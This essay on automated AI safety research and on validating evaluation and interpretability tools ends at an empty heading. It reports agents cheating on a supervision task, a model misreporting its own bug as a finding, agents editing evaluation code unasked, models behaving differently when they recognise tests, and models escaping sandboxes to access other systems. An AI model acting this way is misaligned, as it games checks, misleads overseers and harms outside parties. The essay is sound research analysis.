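Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from April, set them a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher. Anthropic measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

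$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, $P_{\text{trained}}$ is the strong model's performance after the weak model has trained it, and $P_{\text{best}}$ is the strong model's best possible performance. If the weak model scores 60%, the trained model scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

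Two human researchers spent a week improving four methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours between them, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They did much worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

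The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, so the method may have had more value than the trial could detect. Anthropic also says the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they were given. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer.

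In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train each failure out of a small model. Every attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a team could keep going for up to 48 hours. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of

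$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on benchmark $b$. With a geometric mean, a method that fixes two benchmarks and does nothing for a third scores zero. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained baseline on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents costs about $960 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The agents also need computing power for training, which the $960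 doesn't include.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. A more informative test of design knowledge compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If experienced researchers had important knowledge that the agents lacked, the runs that started from their ideas should have done better.

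They may have given none because the agents already had much of that knowledge in writing. Every run began with a survey of published methods, and the agents borrowed heavily from these. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach published in 2023. Removing the survey from one sycophancy run cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a single run is weak evidence. The agents seem to have learned enough of the theory from papers in this case, at least when they could correct their misunderstandings by checking a score.

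The August study also eases some of the doubts raised by April's failed production trial. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

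### Tests of judgment without a score

Agents look much weaker when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November rerun, described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, where two scored near chance and one scored below it.

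With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a score of 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing, and a score slightly below 50% is probably due to chance. But the best model was more than three standard errors below the human estimate, and there is no sign here that judgment is improving as quickly as coding.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that the weakness is in finding concrete approaches. It had six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what those communities published in 2026. The models found the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This scoring could penalize a good idea that nobody else had, but in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

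Political economy shows the opposite pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Perhaps study design is easier in a field with well-established methods. Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The evidence is mixed, and a model's taste seems to depend a lot on the field and on what it has to judge.

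Epoch AI's test of models on its own work comes closer to the job of building a tool. In the October round, six models each had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in areas such as research design and building interactive data tools, with roughly the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, and better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

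When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake would be serious in an evaluation harness. The code ran and produced numbers, so it might well have passed a test suite. Noticing the problem required understanding what the experiment was supposed to measure.

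*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November's round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so models could meet the standard soon. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to review and choose between their own designs wouldn't have helped much.

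### What a score can settle

Anthropic's agents did so well because someone had already defined success and written a program to measure it. TASTE and Epoch AI's tasks also had standards, but the models couldn't check their work against those standards while working.

A score lets an agent make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. If one idea in 50 is good, 150 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one good idea ($1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$), and the agent can use a reliable score to identify it. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might compensate for a lack of taste, and that evaluating them could then become the main bottleneck.

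Without a score, an agent has to choose by judgment. Suppose it has 128 designs, only one of them good, and compares them in pairs in a seven-round knockout tournament. If the agent judges each pair correctly 60% of the time, the good design wins all seven rounds with probability $0.6^7$, or about 3%. At the human rate of 77%, it wins about 16% of the time. TASTE's pairs may be harder to judge than a good design against a bad one, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they show that people would also do badly if they had to choose from so many designs without testing them.

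Even with a score, an agent needs a reasonable chance of having the right idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match the gains from a recently published training technique that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In the August study, by contrast, the agents could combine published methods, which the agent in the CT study also did well. A new architecture has fewer published methods to combine, so agents may have more trouble with it.

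In effect, people gave the August agents an evaluation harness. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, defined the behavior that counted as each one and selected the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They also decided how much a method could reduce general ability, and their check allows drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The agents did more than what Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation, because they came up with the training methods themselves. But people made the decisions that a team has to make when it redesigns a harness, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without benchmarks, agents have nothing to improve against.

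Some design decisions can therefore move into the share of work that agents speed up in Amdahl's formula. If a team has a score it trusts, agents can use it to choose an autoencoder's size, its penalty and much of its training method, even if the score doesn't measure what the team cares about. Agents can also find the fastest way to record activations, because anyone can time the code and compare the results.

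It is harder to decide what should replace attention patterns in Qwen3.5's recurrent layers. An agent could write 50 candidate replacements overnight, but to rank them it would need to know what researchers used attention patterns for, which of those uses still make sense in a recurrent layer, and what would make an answer useful.

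## Checking a tool when the old answers no longer apply

Once someone has chosen a design, a coding agent may be able to build the tool overnight. The team then has to check whether it measures what they want to measure, and after a redesign they can't check this by comparing the new tool with the old one.

### Correct code and valid measurements

A test harness built for chat would miss an agent that leaks a customer's card details at step 40 of a long run and still completes its task. The old harness's scores therefore can't show whether its replacement works. If the two harnesses give a model the same score, both could be right, or both could have missed such a leak. If the scores differ, the new harness may have caught something the old one missed, or it may have a bug.

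A harness can do what its specification requires and still not measure what people take it to measure, because the specification may not capture what its designers meant. Such a harness is correct but not valid. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task in which an agent is told to "sort the records". The test accepts only descending order by a secondary key, which the instructions never mention. The test code may do what its programmer wanted, but it fails agents that followed the instructions.

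*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes agent tasks as coupled systems, in which scripts, tests and sometimes model judges turn a written description into a score. Coding agents make the scripts and tests faster to write. But if an agent misreads the description and then writes both the scorer and its tests, every test will pass because both contain the same mistake.

Interpretability tools are also hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a correct output would be. If researchers already knew which features a model used, they wouldn't need an autoencoder to find them. They therefore rely on indirect checks, such as running the tool where there is nothing to find, comparing it with a much simpler method, or hiding something in a model to see whether the tool finds it.

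### Randomised controls

A randomised control tests whether a score is good evidence that a tool works. A researcher scrambles the part of the model or tool that should affect the score, then measures the score again. If the score hardly changes, it isn't good evidence.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) made this check well known. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, and separately trained a network on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Some other methods, including Guided Backpropagation, kept producing maps that neatly outlined the object, although the network no longer encoded anything about objects. Those methods were behaving much like edge detectors, and people had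 trusted their maps because they looked sensible.

Language researchers had the same problem with probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered such properties with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

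Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to autoencoders, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. An autoencoder learns a direction for each feature, which is the pattern the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds a set of activations. In the mildest of their three controls, they gave each feature a random direction and let training turn it by no more than about 37 degrees. In the stricter ones, they fixed either the directions or the patterns that make features active. The control scores were close to those of normal autoencoders:

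| Score | Normal training | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To score interpretability, one language model writes a short description of a feature, and another uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. A feature can therefore score well if it responds to something people can name, even if the model being studied doesn't use the feature.

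The mildest control could still learn a little, so the near-match is less damning than it looks. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to about 0.6, so those two scores reflect some real learning. The concept-detection score doesn't seem to, since at one setting fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as normal training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck.

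They present this as a criticism of the scores and don't draw a conclusion about autoencoders themselves. The criticism still matters for a rebuild. If an agent adapts SAELens to a new architecture and reports an interpretability score of 0.9, the team has learned very little until it knows what a random control scores on that architecture.

### Simple baselines

A tool can beat a random control and still add nothing to what a researcher could learn by talking to the model. To check whether a tool adds anything, researchers compare it with the simplest method given the same information.

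In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a description with ten fields, and its rule used one to four of those fields. An investigator built from two language models was given ten of the copy's decisions and had to predict the other 90. In some trials it was also given one interpretability tool's output for those ten decisions.

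With the ten decisions alone, the investigator predicted 75.0% correctly when the copies had no training in explaining themselves. The tools changed this by surprisingly little:

| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Logit lens (reads activations as early predictions) | 74.6% |
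| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |

The investigator scored 74.9% with the autoencoder and did just as well without it. The score would look respectable without that baseline, since guessing gets about half right. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that took a vote among all the decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored 77.1% without a language model or access to activations, though it had the advantage of being built for rules that were trees.

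The investigator might have used the tools' output badly, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether the raw output itself distinguished fields in the rule from fields outside it. Gradient methods distinguished them fairly well, while the autoencoder signals did no better than chance.

The best baseline depends on whether the model is honest. Zhong and colleagues taught some copies of a model to explain their real rule and others to give a false explanation. Prompting the honest copies for a reason gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any interpretability tool. Prompting the dishonest ones gave 73.1%, worse than ignoring the explanation. Gradient methods beat the ten-decision baseline by a few points in both cases, which is an advantage if one suspects a model of lying. A team that used only the weaker baseline, or tested only honest models, would have reached a different conclusion about the same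 tool.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding out how one model's behaviour differs from another's. A language model that read both models' answers did about as well as a method based on autoencoder features. But two methods can also perform equally well because both fail. One of the test models had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected this, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues could tell that both methods had missed it only because they already knew it was there.

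### Planted ground truth

The simplest way to plant a ground truth is to generate artificial data, which doesn't require a language model. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, a seemingly good result, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth found 43%. Missing rare features is a problem for safety work because the behaviour of most concern may be rare.

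Planting a behaviour in a real model takes more steps. A researcher trains a chosen behaviour into a copy of the model, checks that the copy shows it, and often trains the copy not to disclose it. An investigator who doesn't know what was planted then tries to find it with and without the tool.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) followed these steps with 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each copy had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the copy and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It ran 16 times for each combination of copy and tool, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

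Using chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by removing the chat format and having the copy continue many pieces of raw text written by a helper model. It didn't look inside the model. Autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the copy towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered copies reported faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those.

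There were exceptions. One of the copies that were easiest to audit was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with autoencoder features, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. In other cases, a tool produced the right clue but the investigator didn't follow it up, so a tool's poor results partly reflect the investigator's performance.

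The answer also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of copy and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, most tools did worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future model with a fault that no one planted. A team that tested its new tool on only the easiest type could become far too confident in it.

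A planted model therefore needs checking too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes comparing it with the original model on general knowledge, conversation quality, and the naturalness of its reasoning and activations. The paper examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that training had damaged them. Their conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's score, and their naturalness of reasoning was 46.7%. After gentler retraining, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*.

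There is no simple correction for this. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained a set of medical models to have hidden biases. The better-preserved models revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. These are correlations, and the measures differed, but they suggest that the training method can determine which tool appears to work.

### Faulty tasks and faulty scores

A person can at least check an evaluation harness's verdicts by reading the task and the log. Audits of agent benchmarks have done this, with discouraging results. In 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reported that, of ten benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with the tasks themselves and seven had scoring that didn't reliably show whether an agent had succeeded.

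Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, environment and scoring code, and looked for contradictions between them. It found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks. Half the problems in the safety and alignment benchmarks were in the scoring, including unreliable model judges and tests that covered too little.

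When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and some models changed places in the rankings. Removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise scores, so the auditor's accuracy matters. Reviewers checked a sample of 56 major faults it reported, and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected 21 faults, and the same auditing system, running an earlier model, found 14 of them. If the 73% rate held for all the major faults the auditor reported, about 19% of all the tasks would have a major fault.

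Long runs are harder to score because an agent has more ways to succeed that the scorer's programmer didn't foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rates varied a lot between benchmarks. Among the runs with a clear verdict, WebArena had wrongly failed five of 23, while WorkArena, which checks specific database records, had wrongly failed none.

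If an agent scores 40% on such a benchmark but 10.7% of its failures are really successes, its true score is about 46%. That error is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't estimate how many successes were undeserved. In a safety harness, an undeserved success is more dangerous than a false failure, because a developer will probably look into a failure but has little reason to reread a run that passed. Newer benchmarks often use a language model to judge the whole run. Such a judge can recognise unexpected solutions, but Dong and colleagues point out that each one has to be validated too.

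### When the model recognises the test

Even a harness with sound tasks and accurate scoring can give the wrong impression if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Let $a$ be the share of tests a model recognises, $r$ its failure rate on those, and $u$ its failure rate on the rest. The harness measures

$$m = ar + (1-a)u$$

but people usually want to know $u$, which is probably closer to the failure rate in ordinary use. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, $r$ is zero and $u = m/(1-a)$.

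The difficulty is finding $a$. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2.3% of cases, the model mentioned without prompting that it was being tested. When the Institute's researchers asked it after the interaction, it identified 45.5% of tests. For the older Opus 4.5, the figures were 11.0% and 12.5%. Judged only by unprompted remarks, the newer model would seem less aware of tests.

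If Opus 4.6 had a measured failure rate of 2%, $u$ would be about 2.05% with $a$ at 2.3%, and about 3.7% with $a$ at 45.5%. Neither value of $a$ is quite right, because a model that recognises a test when someone asks may not have thought about it earlier. The assumption about $r$ is uncertain too. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little effect on models' answers.

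A tool that detected from a model's activations when it recognised a test would help, but validating one requires knowing which tests the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make the model reveal this by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning but left the symbol in its answers. The symbol then served as a label for whether the model believed it was being tested when it gave each answer.

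They used the label to test three types of detector. They had built all three on the original model so that none could contain information about the symbol's meaning. They measured accuracy as the probability that a detector gives a higher score to an answer with the symbol than to one without, so 0.5 is chance. Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median accuracy of 0.66. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72. Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. On one of the four benchmarks, all three were close to chance.

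A planted test still needs a simple baseline. In another benchmark, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an accuracy of 0.973, so a detector could have looked almost perfect by picking up that word alone.

The planted label also has limits. It almost vanished when Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not in a test, which is good evidence that the label tracks something about testing. But it mostly followed exam-like cues, such as multiple-choice formats. On two sets of agent tasks, the model used the label in only 6.3% and 0.4% of runs, even when they told it that it was being evaluated. So the label works best on short questions, and a team that wanted to validate a detector for long agent runs would have to plant a new label.

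### How a bug fix can change the result

Errors in evaluation code are hard to notice because they often produce believable results. In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, zihaoliu points out that if a bug sets an agent's reward permanently to zero, the agent may look as if it is declining to cheat. The same post describes a script that accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars", which lowered DeepSeek-R1's rank on a benchmark. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an inconsistency between two parts of the setup could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

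Coding agents add to the risk because they fix errors quickly and people may not read the fixes. Researchers at SPAR had seen agents change evaluation code without being asked. An agent doesn't need a motive to do this, as an invented example illustrates.

A harness runs an agent 1,000 times to see how often the agent sends customer data to outsiders. The agent does so in 50 runs, so the true failure rate is 5%. At the end of each run, the harness writes a summary listing the agent's actions, and the scorer searches that list for forbidden ones. But 100 runs, mostly long and messy ones, reach the time limit before the harness can write a summary, and 30 of the 50 leaks happen in those runs.

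The scorer crashes when it finds no summary. A coding agent fixes the crash by treating a missing summary as an empty list of actions, a common way to handle missing data. An empty list contains no forbidden actions, so all 100 unfinished runs pass. The harness now reports 20 leaks in 1,000 runs, or 2%.

Every test passes, and the tests run every line of the scorer. The scorer fails a list with a forbidden action, passes a list without one, and no longer crashes when a summary is missing. But the 95% confidence interval around the result is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, which doesn't include the true rate. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

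The agent could have fixed the crash in other ways:

| Treatment of an unfinished run | Leaks counted | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Leave it out | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |
| Fail it | 120 of 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Search the full log up to the time limit | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |

All four fixes stop the crash, and a programmer could defend any of them. The crash happened because the specification didn't cover unfinished runs. By fixing the crash, the agent also decided what the harness measures, which nobody had asked it to do. The old chat harness couldn't have exposed the mistake either, since single answers rarely ran out of time.

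Reading logs would probably expose the problem. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen passing runs would have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one missed leak. The chance would rise to about 97% if they suspected the unfinished runs and read only ten of those. The person most likely to suspect them is someone who understands how the harness decides that a run is over.

Monitoring agents for cheating wouldn't help much here. Anthropic ran its automated alignment researchers in August and had a model read about 1,600 of their transcripts. Anthropic reports that the model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Those attempts tended to show in the agents' reasoning. An agent that honestly fixes a crash isn't trying to cheat, so its reasoning would look innocent.

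### Agents as testers and auditors

One reply is that agents can do the checking too. They can write tests, audit benchmarks and build planted models, and several of the studies above depended on them for this work. It would have been impractical for a team to read 34,285 benchmark tasks by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote the 164,470 documents that Donnelly and colleagues used. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human investigators with an agent partly because people can't repeat a search once they know the answer, while a fresh copy of an agent can repeat it as often as needed.

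Randomised controls benefit the most from coding agents. An agent can scramble a component, retrain the autoencoder and compare the scores without anyone knowing what the right features are. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the main remaining requirement is computing time. A team could reasonably require such a control for every new version of an interpretability tool. Somebody still has to choose what to randomise, but the same choice can often be reused for later versions.

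Baselines are also quick to write, but choosing one that is fair and strong enough is harder, and an agent aiming to make its own tool look good could do so by choosing a weak one. Once researchers have fixed the comparison, agents can spend a long time trying to improve a tool against it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve their investigator, for around $600. Claude Code tested 78 variants and raised accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching, but found no new kind of signal.

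Models with planted behaviours are getting easier to build, though Donnelly and colleagues say theirs still took a lot of work. After each stage of training, they had to check that the model kept its abilities and that the symbol still meant what it should. An agent can run most of those checks, but somebody has to judge whether the planted behaviour resembles the one they fear. A model trained on 40,000 documents to favour Russia may hide its bias quite differently from a model that picked up a similar bias by accident.

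Agents are best at auditing a task when it contradicts itself. An agent can notice that the instructions mention a program that isn't installed, or that a test requires something the instructions left out. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring because their auditor needed a verifiable answer to check against. A redesigned safety harness may have few such answers. Its designers have to decide, for example, whether an agent that starts to leak data and then stops itself has failed.

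Even where answers exist, agents haven't removed people from the process. Dong and colleagues had two models from different companies label all 150 runs. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of them. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 on which the models agreed, in case both models had made the same mistake. No person had to read the other 46. Better models will probably disagree less often, but their agreement is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistaken idea of success.

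In terms of Amdahl's law, agents add part of validation to the share of a rebuild that they speed up. They can run controls, write obvious tests and search for contradictions at a scale people can't match. They could also reduce the remaining work by listing every case the specification leaves open, such as the unfinished runs, before writing code to handle it. A person who knows what the harness is for could then settle each case in minutes.

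## Getting others to rely on a rebuilt tool

Even if a team designs a tool well and checks it carefully, other people may not trust its results. The team's own trust may be enough for an internal experiment, but many safety results are meant to persuade someone else, such as another lab, a regulator or a board deciding whether to release a model. Most of these people will never test the tool themselves, so their confidence depends largely on who else has used it and who has been free to inspect it.

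### Faults that only use reveals

Suppose a harness has a fault that affects one research project in 100. A team that runs 10 projects has about a 10% chance of encountering it. If many teams share the harness and run 300 projects between them, the chance that at least one project is affected is about 95%. Someone still has to notice the fault and report it, but one fix then helps every team that uses the harness.

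If 20 groups each have an agent write a private harness and run 15 projects on it, each group has about a 14% chance of running into a fault like this in its own code. A group that finds one can't help the others much, because their code probably has different faults.

Many faults can survive careful work. METR had already used the 170 tasks behind its time horizons for its best-known results when it removed 15 of them and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the set in total. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could easily exploit.

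Sharing a harness also makes scores comparable, provided everyone uses the same settings. If 20 groups each test a different model on their own harness, someone who wants a fair comparison has to choose one harness and run the other 19 models on it. Coding agents don't make these reruns much cheaper, because most of the expense is in running the models.

Evaluations change even when the harness stays the same. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, labels each one with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number changes when old and new scores may not be fairly comparable, and the letter changes when only the way of calling the evaluation has changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that after a number change users have to re-run evaluations, such as by running every older model on the new version, which can be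 expensive for agent benchmarks. A group that lets an agent keep improving its private harness may have no record of when its old scores stopped being comparable.

METR's update illustrates how much can depend on this. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short forum summary, notes that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and METR's comparison of the two platforms suggests that the new tasks, not the move to Inspect, caused the rise.

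### What Inspect's users share

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) later argued that this would build trust by letting independent researchers and institutions review the code. More than 240 people have since contributed to it, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Other governments use it for their own evaluations. METR has built a cloud platform on top of it, and Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

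Apollo's stated reason was that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", particularly secure sandboxes for agents and interpretability tooling. Coding agents weaken this reason. If those months of work now take days, a group in the same position could sensibly keep its own framework and avoid a long trial of Inspect. But it would give up the benefit of sharing a tool with other users, whom coding agents can't replace.

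The sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs during a test, is probably the riskiest part to rewrite, because a mistake in it can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If companies with large security teams make such mistakes, a small group has little reason to trust a sandbox that an agent wrote overnight, since the agent's tests would cover only the escape routes it had thought of.

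A group that needs something unusual can often avoid a full rewrite. Inspect accepts extensions from other packages, including new ways of scoring, so a coding agent can write the unusual part while the group keeps the shared core. The UK AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, describes the infrastructure around Inspect, such as components for isolating agents and managing calls to model providers. It says every team attempting serious evaluation had been developing much of this infrastructure from scratch. Researchers can also adopt these components one at a time.

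Sharing a harness can also spread errors. If Inspect has a scoring bug, all its users may get the same wrong number and take their agreement as confirmation. A second harness, built independently, could expose the bug. This is the best argument for having more than one, though it doesn't require every group to have its own.

### When a model debugs its own tests

Developers now use their models to work on the tools that test those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, is unusually open about this. Under time pressure, staff used the model extensively through Claude Code to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

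Anthropic judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it thinks models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since the model may have helped debug some of the evaluations Anthropic relied on. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an outside critique, credits Anthropic with more transparency than any other leading lab but objects that the company acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. Anthropic says only that it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, which it doesn't describe.

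Anthropic also mentions that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This can cause problems even if the model has no bad intentions, because it has the same misconceptions when it fixes a scorer as when it takes the test. For example, a model that wrongly believes it may send customer data to a company's suppliers may do so during a test and also write a scorer that lets such transfers pass. A person or an unrelated model would make mistakes too, but they would be less likely to match those of the model being tested.

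Parts of the assessment didn't depend on Anthropic's own evaluation code. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs did some testing, and an internal stress-testing team reviewed the reports on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already roughly reached the benchmark thresholds meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could. A faulty scorer would have made little difference to that conclusion.

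In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision, and that outside testers get only days. That is enough time to run a test harness they already trust, but hardly enough to build one and find its faults. An independent check therefore depends on someone maintaining a second set of tools between releases.

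### What auditors have to examine

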